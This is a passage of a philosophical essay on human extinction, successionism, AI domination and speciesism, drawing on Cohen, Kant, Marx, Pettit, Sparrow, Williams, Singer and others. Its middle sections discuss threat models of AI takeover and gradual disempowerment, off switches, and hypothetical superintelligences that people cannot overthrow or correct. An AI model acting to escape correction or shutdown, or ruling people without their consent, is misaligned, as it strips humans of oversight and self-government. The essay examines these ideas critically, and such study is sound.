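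Mogensen groups Cohen with Frick as philosophers whose arguments treat humanity as something to conserve. Applied to humanity, Cohen's reasoning gives a ground that Frick's lacks for objecting to our replacement by machines with all our capacities and somewhat better lives. The machines would not be the thing we already have. His conservatism allows additions, so someone who accepts it can welcome a new chapel on an empty site, or conscious machines that live alongside people. It also does not protect everything old. Cohen remained a critic of capitalism and argued that injustice has no value to conserve.

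The reason to keep what exists can be outweighed, however. Suppose the old chapel is worth 100 and we add 20 because it already exists, a figure Cohen does not give. We should then keep it over a replacement worth 110, but not over one worth 130. Successionists usually promise much larger improvements, and a judge who believed Faggella might have to value the machines at 10,000. Cohen's argument is therefore much more useful against a modest improvement than against a very large one, unless some existing things should not be exchanged for anything, however valuable, as Kant said of persons.

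Cohen's principle also favours whatever exists at the time. Once the new chapel has stood for a century, a follower of Cohen will defend it against a plan to rebuild the old one. Similarly, if machines had replaced us long ago and were living good lives, that follower would have a reason to protect them from anyone who wanted to bring humans back at the machines' expense. So Cohen gives a reason to keep present humans, but he does not think humans are better than machines.

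### Complaints and the unborn

*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. Extinction would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, and cause existing people pain or early death. It might also cause them psychological trauma.

She assesses these reasons using contractualism, the theory T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. The objection must be made on behalf of a person whom the principle would burden. People who will never exist bear no burdens, so they have no objection to a principle that lets others remain childless. The loss of civilisation counts only so far as it makes someone's life worse. That leaves the last two reasons, so extinction would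 not be wrong if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered against their will as a result.

Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that merely possible people cannot be harmed by never existing and so have no claim to be born. Beard and Kaczmarek object to this assumption in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. But dropping it creates a serious difficulty. A couple who stopped at two children would be turning down claims from all the other children they might have had. The couple's claims to run their own lives could outweigh those children's claims, but it seems odd that there would be any claims to outweigh.

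We can accept that assumption and still think humanity ought to continue, because contractualism covers only what people owe one another. Suppose a man owns the last surviving Vermeer, which nobody else will ever see, and he burns it to keep warm on a mild evening. He may have wronged nobody, but he had a good reason not to do it. Similarly, Finneron-Burns might be right that voluntary extinction wrongs no one, and Frick might also be right that people have a reason to prevent it.

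The difference between a reason and a claim affects what people may do to keep humanity going. If the unborn had claims, a government might try to justify pressing people to have children, as it justifies making parents pay for their children's upkeep. If there is only a reason, like the reason to save the painting, people may pay for nurseries and try to persuade their neighbours to have children, but it is much harder to see how they could be entitled to force a woman to bear a child for the sake of humanity.

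### Experiments on how bad extinction seems

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. According to The Psychologist, he thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because even a tiny number of survivors could carry on a civilisation that might last for millions of years. He expected most people to disagree. In a talk, Schubert (2018) treated this expectation as a psychological hypothesis that he and his colleagues could test.

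In *The psychology of existential risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a slightly altered version of the question to 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British universities' student populations. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity, and one that killed everyone. They thought that extinction ought to be prevented, but most did not find it uniquely bad, meaning that they did not judge the difference between near-extinction and extinction to be greater than the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction.

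The researchers then varied the question. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when extinction involved less direct harm, when it meant losing a utopian future, or when the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people mostly think about the immediate death and suffering of other humans and pay less attention to the future. The result for animals supports this explanation. Few people would claim that the future of an animal species is worth more than the whole future of civilisation, so something probably draws their attention away from the future when the victims are human.

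These answers do not show that most people hold an equivalence view. Suppose a participant gives the deaths of 99% of humanity a badness of 99, the deaths of the remaining 1% a badness of 1, and the loss of all later generations a badness of 50. The first step then has a badness of 99 and the second a badness of 51, so she does not count as finding extinction uniquely bad, even though she thinks it involves a serious further loss. She would have to rate that loss above 98 to agree with Parfit.

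A survey also cannot settle whether extinction is bad. Majorities have been wrong about moral questions before, and people who change their minds after a prompt may have noticed something important or may only be following the prompt's suggestion. But philosophers who write about extinction often appeal to what most of us would feel, as Scheffler does about the doomsday scenario, and experiments can test such claims. If opinions depend heavily on wording, philosophers should be slow to base a theory on them.

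The result about utopia is the most useful for a humanist. It suggests that people, like Frick, care about what the future would be like, not just whether it has humans in it. It also fits an objection to the total view that the philosopher Owen Clifton raises in a paper that Queen's University announced. He argues that losing a dystopia seems far less terrible than losing a utopia, even if the dystopia contains more total happiness.

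### Descendants and the survival of humanity

Anyone who thinks humanity ought to continue has to know what would count as continuing. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that we bring into existence. On Bostrom's definition, intelligent machines could kill every human being without making humanity extinct. So two people who both want to prevent "human extinction" might want opposite things if they define humanity differently.

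Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She tests the definition on a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. The species would survive, but without language, art or science, and she thinks humanity would have ended. She thinks it would also have ended if uploads or AI replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. Her inclusion of flourishing is harder to accept, because it implies that humanity would be extinct if a world government made everyone wretched, even with billions of people still alive. It seems better to say that humanity had survived in a terrible state, since its people would still have their dignity and a claim to rescue.

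Andrea Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* starts with the more basic question of what we fundamentally are. Animalists hold that we are living organisms of a certain kind. Defenders of the psychological approach hold that we are minds or selves, which depend on organisms but are not identical to them. The usual test case is a brain transplant. If surgeons moved your brain into another body and your memories and character went with it, many people would say that you had moved too, and animalists have to explain why that judgment is wrong.

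If animalism is true, a machine that is not a living organism cannot be one of us. On the psychological approach, whether a machine could be one of us depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness requires living tissue, ordinary computers are excluded, but a machine with a biological nervous system might not be. If a mind depends only on how its states work together, and not on what it is made of, an AI could count as one of us. Sauchelli doubts that present systems do, because he is not convinced that consciousness like ours is possible without biology.

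Both theories concern individuals, but the survival of humanity depends on how one generation follows another. Your granddaughter will not remember your childhood or carry out your intentions, so psychological continuity does not connect her to you. She continues humanity because she was born into it and grew up in it. In the cases below, several of which come from Sauchelli and Finneron-Burns, some of the possible connections between generations hold while others fail.

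| Case | Biological descent from humans | Psychological continuity with earlier people | Inherited human culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later species that still reads our books | Yes | No | Yes |
| People without reason after the virus | Yes | Mostly lost | No |
| People who keep their brains but replace their bodies | Yes, but the original organism may have ended | Yes | Yes |
| Uploaded people | No, only copied from humans | Yes, if uploading preserves the mind | Yes |
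| New conscious machines that learn from us | No | No | Yes |

If Finneron-Burns is right about the virus, descent alone is not enough for humanity to continue. Culture alone is not enough either. If aliens found our libraries after we had died out and adopted our songs and laws, our culture would survive, but humanity would still be extinct. Psychological continuity could let people alive today survive into a posthuman future, but it cannot explain how humanity has continued so far.

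Sauchelli considers a combined condition, under which human survival means the survival of *Homo sapiens* or any other organisms properly related to it. The relation might include both ancestry and the ability to appreciate and develop our culture. The later species in the first row would pass, and so would descendants gradually enhanced over many generations. New machines would fail because they are not organisms. If everyone replaced so much of their body that the remaining living tissue was not enough to make them an organism, the condition would have the awkward implication that humanity had died out, even though the same people still went to work and remembered their weddings. Sauchelli suspects that many who worry about extinction would reject this, and suggests that they would do better to adopt the psychological approach.

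Which connection gives us a reason to care may matter more than who deserves the name "humanity". Frick's reason depends on capacities, which uploads and new machines could share. Scheffler's depends largely on whether somebody will carry on what we are doing, so successors who inherit our culture would go far towards satisfying it. Cohen's requires the survival of the particular thing that exists now. A chapel can remain the same chapel while masons replace its stones over centuries, and humanity might likewise remain the same humanity if it altered itself slowly. But building a better chapel next door, with the same masons and drawings, would not preserve the original.

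## Judging by human emancipation

People who judge posthuman futures by human emancipation want nobody to live at another's mercy, and want people to stay in charge of the powers they have made, including markets, states and machines. They object to a future in which humanity survives for thousands of years but has no say in how it lives, even if everyone is comfortable.

In "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant described enlightenment as people's emergence from self-imposed tutelage. By tutelage he meant the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. It is self-imposed when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. Kant also blamed laziness, since people can avoid the trouble of thinking for themselves by relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for diet.

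Someone who lets a chatbot decide what she eats, whom she marries and how she votes fits this description. But relying on experts isn't always tutelage, since it is sensible for a ship's passengers to rely on the captain. It becomes tutelage when people can no longer question the guide or do without it. Kant also asked whether clergymen could swear to keep a fixed creed forever, and so keep the people under permanent guardianship. He answered that no generation may bind later ones in this way, and called the attempt a crime against human nature. By the same reasoning, voters today might delegate some decisions to machines for ten years, but they could not give up all decisions permanently on behalf of their great-grandchildren.

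### Marx on work and human nature

Kant hoped that free public discussion would make people more independent. Karl Marx thought even brave and well-informed people would be unfree if they had to work as wage labourers did. His Paris notebooks of 1844, now called the *Economic and Philosophic Manuscripts*, describe four aspects of the worker's alienation. The last column of the table below applies them to a world where machines do all the work and make all the important decisions.

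| The worker is alienated from | In the factory | Under the machines |
|---|---|---|
| The product | What she makes belongs to her employer and increases his power over her | Machines that people built, and trained on human writing, now rule them |
| The activity of working | She works under orders to earn a living, and feels like herself only afterwards | Nobody has to work |
| Her "species-being", the human capacity for free and conscious activity | She uses it only to stay alive | People can paint or garden, but cannot shape their society |
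| Other people | She meets them as rivals or bosses | Competition for jobs ends, but those who own the machines may become a new class of bosses |

Marx would have welcomed the end of forced work. In the third volume of *Capital*, he wrote that the realm of freedom begins only where work done from necessity ends. But he added in the same passage that the producers should together control their dealings with nature, instead of being ruled by them as by a blind power. If machines took over every important decision, people would have the free time Marx wanted but not the common control.

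Marx's complaint assumes that people have a nature that alienation can injure. If people are whatever their society makes them, a society that makes them contented has injured nobody. Some readers think Marx gave up the idea of human nature in 1845, when he wrote that the human essence is, in its reality, "the ensemble of the social relations". The French Marxist Louis Althusser based an antihumanist reading of Marx on this supposed break in his thought.

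The political theorist Norman Geras argued against this reading in *Marx and Human Nature* (1983). He pointed out that the sentence could mean either that social relations shape what people are like or that human nature shows itself in those relations. Both claims are consistent with there being a human nature. Marx also kept using the idea. In *The German Ideology*, which he and Friedrich Engels began soon afterwards, history starts with people who need food, drink, clothing and shelter. In *Capital*, he distinguishes human nature in general from human nature as each period modifies it. Geras added that Marx's theory of history would make little sense without a human nature, because people's shared needs explain why they produce anything.

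The texts support Geras on what Marx believed, but they do less to show what is wrong with a comfortable life under machines. Geras found in Marx a need for varied activity and personal development as well as for food and shelter. A good guardian could provide for all of these, so someone who still objects has to explain what is wrong with having a master.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the explanation that republicans have taken from ancient Rome. On his definition, an agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will, even if it never uses that power. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for talking about politics, but lets her say what she likes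 at election time. She speaks freely only because her employer permits it, so in Pettit's view she has latitude but not liberty.

The Romans made the same point with the slave of a gentle master, an image Pettit discussed in an interview with Persuasion. Such a slave may do as he pleases all day, but he will probably adapt his behaviour to what his master wants, because he expects the master to step in otherwise. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies this tradition to AI, concludes that the master controls him without ever interfering.

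Pettit wants law and custom to secure each person's basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing their own affairs, well enough that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This does not require complete protection from everyone. By this test, someone whose neighbour could have her arrested at any time is unfree, even if she feels safe and learns of the neighbour's power only years later.

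In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if we were lucky, the machines might keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replied that no one should want to depend on that sort of luck. Sparrow argues that even the friendly superintelligence many researchers hope to build would dominate us, because it would have the power to interfere in our lives regardless of our interests. Democratic governments also have great power, but citizens can demand reasons for its use and, as a last resort, overthrow them, whereas no one could overthrow a machine clever enough to defeat every attempt.

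In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) observed that this reasoning would also give us grounds to hope that God does not exist. A perfectly good God could interfere in our choices too, and we could not overthrow him or meet him as equals. Some atheists would gladly accept this conclusion. Christopher Hitchens compared life under such a God to life in North Korea.

Luck's other argument is harder to dismiss. He imagines that humanity grows decadent and decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxuries. If our friendly AI cannot act against our wishes, we go ahead. If it can, it stops us. The second future is better, so Luck thinks we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

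The example does show that someone should be able to prevent a massacre. But courts and police prevent murders without unlimited power over everyone else, and a machine could have a similarly narrow task. A ruler that may intervene whenever it thinks it should also gets to decide what is right. Luck points out that parents dominate their children, and that this seems acceptable. But children grow up, and it would be wrong for parents to try to stay in charge of them for life. Luck does not claim that humanity is too immature to govern itself, and he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of master.

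Pettit's paper responds to a rival view, held by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, that might seem more favorable to machine rule. Kolodny thinks the main evil is subordination, or standing beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that only individual natural persons can stand in this relation. If he is right, people who all lived under one machine might be nobody's inferiors. A supporter of guardianship could even argue that it would end hierarchies among humans. But Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself, and equal treatment by a machine would not make people free, just as equal treatment by guards does not free prisoners.

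### A ruler with an off switch

Suppose a machine runs a country's courts, hospitals and power stations. If people can easily switch it off, it is more like a civil servant than a master, because it keeps its power only as long as they agree.

If only a dozen engineers can shut the machine down, it may be their servant, but they dominate everyone else. If the whole country can shut it down but no longer knows how to run a hospital without it, doing so would kill thousands of patients, so the machine could safely ignore the threat. People would also need to know when to shut it down, and a machine that supplied all their news could misrepresent their options, which Pettit counts as interference.

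Even a good off switch gives people only crude control. A man whose disability payment the machine has wrongly refused cannot ask the country to shut down its government, so he needs a way to appeal. Sparrow quotes Pettit's earlier work on this point, which requires that people be able to contest particular decisions as well as remove the ruler. An off switch is still worth having. A declaration on AI and nuclear weapons by The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, calls on governments to forbid fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless there are means to monitor and halt it.

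Even if people could not switch the machine off, its designers might build it so that it could never act against human interests. Sparrow distinguishes this from a machine that never wants to harm us but still could, and so keeps its power over us. He accepts that an inability to act against us would preserve our freedom, but doubts that anyone could impose it on a superintelligence. He also warns that the machine's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own. People who could not correct it would be much like the congregation in Kant's example, whose clergymen had sworn never to change the creed. So the objection to the kind master applies to a machine that nobody can dismiss, but not to one that people can question, correct and replace without unbearable hardship.

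### The loss of agency

People might own obedient machines, have no master, and still do very little for themselves. John Danaher, a philosopher of law at the University of Galway, calls this a crisis of moral patiency. A moral agent acts and takes responsibility, while a moral patient is someone others can help or harm. Each of us is normally both. Danaher fears that as robots do more for us, we will spend more of our lives receiving benefits and less acting. A woman whose machine chooses her friends' presents, writes her letters of condolence and picks the charities she supports is becoming more of a patient, even though nobody is dominating her.

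In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them and that we should welcome their disappearance. But he worries that machines will also break the connection between what people do and what gets done, distract them, and make decisions they cannot understand. In response, he favors a life spent largely on games in a broad sense, where people choose difficult goals for the sake of pursuing them. People still enjoy chess, for example, even though a phone can beat any of them.

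This answer is convincing for personal achievement but less so for politics, because a parliament that people ran as a game would decide nothing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and point out that people can have it at one level and lack it at another. Danaher's players, for example, might have complete control over how they spend their evenings but no control over the laws they live under.

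### Decline without a seizure of power

People could lose control of their society without anyone taking it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, begin by asking why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Even harmful ideas need living people to spread them. The argument then goes as follows:

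1. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all of this work.
2. Firms and states that keep people in charge lose out to those that do not, so most of them hand over both tasks and decisions.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when companies that have grown rich on AI use their money to influence the law.
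5. So people gradually lose their influence over society, perhaps permanently.

No machine has to plan this, and each may do exactly what its owner asked. People might not become poorer. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. If the economy grew a hundredfold while consumers' spending doubled, they would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would fall to 1.4%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

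The third step has some historical support. Governments that rely on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less attentive to their citizens. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still taxes and employs its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also explain that sharing out the profits of AI might not solve the problem, because citizens living on state payments would depend more than ever on a state that needed them less.

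Pettit's definition of domination does not fit this process well, because it requires an agent that knows it has the power to interfere. Here there may be no such agent, only firms that compete and officials who buy better software. Marx's account fits better, because he thought people could be ruled by their own products, even though products have no will. His successors on the left already make this argument about markets. According to Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, some of them call capitalism the real misaligned superintelligence. Asking only whether people have a master would miss this way of losing freedom.

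Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that people act on their expectations, as when depositors ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause major conflicts before machines can replace everyone, and these conflicts might stop or redirect the process.

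Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise. They reply that pressures in the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, which explains why resistance would be difficult but not why there would be so little of it. Jedlička is probably right that there would be more. Its success would depend largely on when it came. Strikes and mutinies have succeeded because employers and generals needed the people who took part. Opponents of automation have that advantage now, but would lose it once machines could do the work and the fighting.

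### Defending human nature or remaking it

People who value emancipation disagree about whether human nature should be set free or is part of what holds people back. Paul Mason, a left-wing British journalist, defends human nature in *Clear Bright Future* (2019). He thinks that decades of free-market politics have taught people to see themselves as mere economic units, which makes them readier to accept control by machines. He responds by reviving the young Marx's view that humans are by nature able to change their circumstances and free themselves. Mason wants machines to do much more of our work, as long as people stay in control of them.

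The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani thinks a commitment to humanity requires more than this. In "The Labor of the Inhuman" (2014), he describes being human as taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. He argues that committing ourselves to something also commits us to its consequences, including those we did not foresee. So people who value humanity for its reason must be prepared to revise their idea of what a human is, and to change themselves accordingly. Negarestani calls this inhumanism, and regards it as a continuation of humanism.

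The xenofeminists reach a similar conclusion from the politics of the body. Their manifesto, which the collective Laboria Cuboniks published in 2015, ends with "If nature is unjust, change nature!" People have long told women that nature intended them for childbearing and housework, and the xenofeminists deny that nature has the authority to decide this. They also welcome alienation, by which they mean nearly the opposite of what Marx meant. If humans never had a natural condition to lose, they are free to build a better condition. Helen Hester, a member of the collective, gives the example of the Del-Em, a simple device that American feminists made in the early 1970s so that women could perform early abortions for one another without a doctor.

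Mason would find it hard to object to every change of this kind. If artificial wombs were safe and a woman wanted a child without being pregnant, emancipation would give no reason to stop her. The Del-Em shows that the xenofeminists care who controls the technology. They would be unlikely to accept a company redesigning its customers' bodies. Both sides can therefore ask whether the people affected by a change chose it and could still reject it later.

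A pill that made workers love obedience would change human nature and leave everyone satisfied, but it would fail this test because it would take away their ability to object. People must keep that ability whatever else they change, which limits how far Negarestani's revisions can go in the name of emancipation. Humanity would not be emancipated if the pursuit of reason left brilliant machines and no people, even if the machines were free.

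### Humanist statements on AI

Organised humanists have focused on who controls AI. Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) draws attention to the rapid concentration of powerful AI capabilities, and Pope Leo's encyclical raises the same concern. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) reports that the declaration sets out ten principles and calls for AI to respect human rights, democratic oversight and each person's dignity. The principles include human judgment and transparency, according to International Policy Digest's *Why Democracy Needs Humanism*. In June 2026, Humanists UK offered the declaration as a framework for British policy (*UK Government urged to adopt humanist AI principles*, 2026).

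Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also appeals to humanism. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes systems that are superintelligent in particular fields, instead of a single system that can improve itself without limit. He says such AI must forever remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity", and credits the humanist tradition with preserving human dignity.

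Suleyman has a commercial interest in this message. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI limited the size of the models Microsoft could train and barred it from independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all tasks). He announced his "humanist" team soon after the companies renegotiated that agreement. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the launch as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up with its competitors. Suleyman's commercial interest is a reason to look for commitments that outsiders can enforce, though it doesn't show that he is insincere.

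His promise also leaves open which people the machines would obey. Humanity can give instructions only through an institution. A machine that obeyed only Microsoft's directors would still be subordinate to human beings, but the directors could use it to dominate everyone else. The Luxembourg Declaration's demand for democratic oversight is therefore closer to what emancipation requires, although a declaration cannot force companies to comply.

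The person who shared Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on the internet forum LessWrong thought it an honest attempt to grapple with the future. A commenter objected to the blanket claim that humans matter more than AI, and worried that Suleyman in particular might go on to conclude that there are no valid ethical concerns about how we treat digital minds. If some machines turn out to be persons, keeping them subordinate forever would make humans their masters, and Pettit's objection would apply however kindly we treated them.

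## Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

If some machines turn out to be persons, one of them might ask why humans should govern it, or why humans should go on existing when better beings could replace them. A humanist might reply "because we are human," but Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for that sort of answer. The charge is serious because the reply has the same form as "because we are white," which is not a valid reason.

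### Equal consideration of interests

Peter Singer made the charge famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), where he compared our attitude to animals with racism. He relied on the principle of equal consideration of interests, which requires us to give similar interests the same weight, no matter whose they are. Equal consideration need not lead to equal treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so we do it no wrong by leaving it off the electoral register. But it does have an interest in avoiding pain, and if a pig and a child are in equal pain, the pig's pain counts as much. The argument runs roughly as follows:

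1. We may give one being's interests more weight than another's similar interests only if a morally relevant difference between the two justifies it.
2. Race is a biological fact, and it is not a morally relevant difference.
3. Species is a biological fact too, and is no more relevant than race.
4. So favouring humans merely because they are human is as unjustified as favouring white people merely because they are white.

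Singer thinks it is usually worse to kill a person, meaning a being with powers such as reason and an awareness of itself over time, than to kill a being without those powers. He therefore does not conclude that a mouse's life matters as much as a woman's. Philosophers call this view personism. It allows conscious machines to count as persons, and it does not guarantee that humans would take priority, since a machine might have more of these powers than we do.

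### Mattering to us and mattering to the universe

The British philosopher Bernard Williams wrote the best-known reply, *The Human Prejudice*, which appeared in 2006, three years after his death. He begins with an old assumption, that human beings have some definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance writers thought our importance was high. Luther thought humanity wretched, but still believed that its wretchedness was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell lamented how small and brief we are in a pitiless universe, and so held on to the assumption while giving us a very low score. (Russell's friend Frank Ramsey said the size of the universe impressed him less, perhaps because he weighed 240 pounds.)

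Williams thinks all of them were measuring humanity against a standard that does not exist. If the universe has no point of view, human beings can be neither important nor unimportant to it. They matter to us, and someone who favours them need not claim anything more. In the same way, a mother can throw a party for her daughter without claiming that the girl is the most important child in the world.

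A critic can drop the cosmic claim and still demand a reason for preferring humans. Williams replies that "it's a human being" already works as a reason. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help for that reason alone, without first asking how intelligent they are. He observes that racists and sexists have seldom relied on race or sex alone as a reason. They discriminated without comment until challenged, then falsely claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans do not usually have a further reason of this kind, and Williams doubts that one would help. Humans have language and literature, but it is hard to see how that settles whom we may eat, unless it is simply better for the world to contain literature than, say, the variety of insects, and that claim assumes the cosmic point of view again.

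He admits that this difference does not prove that the preference isn't a prejudice. A critic could say that the prejudice must be very deep if we cannot even produce bad reasons for it. But he also asks the personist why self-awareness should count when being human does not. If the answer is that we value self-awareness, he replies that we value human beings too.

A set of teaching notes on the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that Williams's opponents can use this argument too. Someone who thinks that suffering matters equally in every species is also judging from a human point of view, and needs a cosmic one no more than Williams does. The argument is therefore enough to answer the accusation that preferring humans is peculiarly irrational, but it does not show that we should go on preferring them.

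Williams also argues against the imaginary judge whom Singer and others use to correct our bias. This Ideal Observer knows of all the suffering in the world and takes it all on equally. Williams thinks that doing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected that the observer would take on the world's happiness as well. The philosopher Christopher Grau defends Williams in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) with a scene from Dostoevsky, in which Alyosha Karamazov refuses to create a happy world if it requires torturing one child. Grau thinks a sane observer would find the joy little consolation.

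This is a good reason not to model our lives on the Ideal Observer, but a weaker reason to count suffering unequally. A surgeon who felt all her patients' pain could not operate, but the pain of a patient she never meets is still as bad as the pain of the one on her table.

### The aliens

So far as we know, no other creature on Earth can ask us to justify how we treat it, but Williams imagines some that could. Intelligent aliens arrive who are reasonable, extremely benevolent and more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans collaborate, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity", much as Basques might defend their identity against a group that wanted to absorb them. The resisters appeal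 to loyalty to one's species. Williams thinks the same loyalty already moves us when we give human beings special consideration. We have had no occasion to spell it out, because no other species could answer with a loyalty of its own.

The collaborators might appeal to moral principles that any rational being could accept. Even these principles might not support the collaborators' case, since two species could agree on justice and still be too different to live together. Williams also imagines kindly aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms and who want to live very close to us. The best arrangement might then be a non-aggression pact, with the two species living far apart.

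In the final version, the fair-minded and far-sighted aliens study our history and conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until someone removes us. Williams does not say that the collaborators would have to agree. But they have decided that human loyalties must be justified by a higher standard, so it is hard to see how they could be sure that their reluctance to die was not another self-serving prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

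Grau quotes Singer's 2009 answer to the question of which side he is on: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he said, we should reject the instinct to stand by our species as we should any other tribal instinct.

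Savulescu discussed the question at greater length in a 2010 essay about what we would owe to enhanced beings. He concluded that humans could resist out of self-interest, which can give people reasons to act even against their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since the question was whether someone who rejects loyalty to the species could justify resistance morally. Grau also thinks Savulescu concedes a lot to the aliens. At one point Savulescu describes his own position as one on which moral status comes in degrees, and he accepts that such a view gives cleverer people a greater right to live. He adds that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

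Both sides overlook a simpler reply, or at least make little of it. Someone can reject every preference for humans and still think it wrong to kill innocent persons to improve the world. She would object to the aliens' plan, and equally to a human plan to remove the aliens. Her view is hardly a self-serving prejudice, because it protects the aliens too. Singer cannot rely on this reply, because he thinks consequences decide what is right, but Kantians can. So Williams's choice between loyalty and collaboration is not exhaustive, since one can condemn forced replacement without loyalty to humanity.

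Loyalty adds more to the case for preferring humans when nobody violates anyone's rights. Suppose the aliens killed no one and persuaded us, with excellent arguments, to leave the planet to them when the last of us died. Rights would give us no reason to refuse, but attachment to our own kind might, and so might Cohen's reason for keeping valuable things that already exist.

### Machines in place of the aliens

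Superior machines could replace the aliens in much of this story. They might be wiser than we are, they could certainly argue with us, and they might reach the same conclusion about us. Someone who would join the resisters against living aliens has no obvious reason to change sides when the aliens are replaced by machines.

But the aliens already have lives and claims of their own when they arrive, whereas the machines don't exist until somebody builds them. Singer's principle governs how we weigh the interests that a decision affects, and a machine we never build has no interests. A preference for humans therefore needs much less defence before the machines exist than afterwards.

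Excluding beings we had made would be harder to justify than resisting an alien invasion. We owe strangers from space fair dealing, but we owe more to beings whom we brought into existence and whose desires we chose. Similarly, a couple who adopt a child cannot later put him out of the house on the ground that the family was there first. We could still defend ourselves if the beings we made attacked us, but it would be hard to justify telling them that they do not belong here when we had chosen to create them.

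Williams also stipulates that his aliens are fair and well informed, but we would have to find out whether a machine was. If engineers trained a system and it generated the verdict that humanity should no longer exist, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the training, and they could not treat the verdict as that of an independent judge. Singer's willingness to side with a fair judge gives us no reason to obey a machine whose fairness we cannot check.

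### What people mean by "human"

Savulescu's main complaint is that species is an arbitrary thing to care about. He argues that being human amounts to having certain chromosomes or being able to breed with certain animals, and that neither fact matters morally. He also asks us to suppose we discovered that half the human population was based on silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we would probably not mind very much, and concludes that species cannot be what we care about.

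Grau replies that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because the ordinary idea of a human being is older than genetics and does not depend on it. François Jaquet thinks that speciesism is wrong, but he agrees about the ordinary idea. In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025), he discusses Anomaly, an imaginary baby invented by the philosopher Travis Timmerman. Anomaly has human parents and looks like any other child, but a mutation means that she could never breed with humans, and her mind will develop no further than a dog's. By a genetic definition, she belongs to another species. Jaquet expects most people to insist that she is still human, and to conclude that the definition doesn't capture what they mean by "human".

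The American philosopher Cora Diamond described what this ordinary idea involves in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). She observed that we do not eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good. A theory based on interests or mental powers has trouble explaining this, because a corpse has neither. Diamond thought that we learn what a human being is partly through such practices, including naming babies and holding funerals. She did not mean this to excuse cruelty to animals, which she wanted people to see as fellow creatures. Jeff McMahan, who rejects appeals to species, concedes that his approach can hardly justify treating dead humans and dead animals so differently. Grau reports that McMahan asks whether this conflict counts against the theory or the practice.

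Diamond's observation is good evidence that people value humanity itself and not only the abilities that most humans have. It also supports valuing humans who lack rational agency, since we give people names whatever their abilities. Kieran Setiya also defends the equal worth of these humans, including people born with severe cognitive disabilities. In *Humanism* (2019), he argues that some of our reasons for caring about humans do not apply to other animals, and that humans can claim certain rights against us that animals cannot. But his comparison is with animals, so it does not settle what we would owe to a machine that could argue with us.

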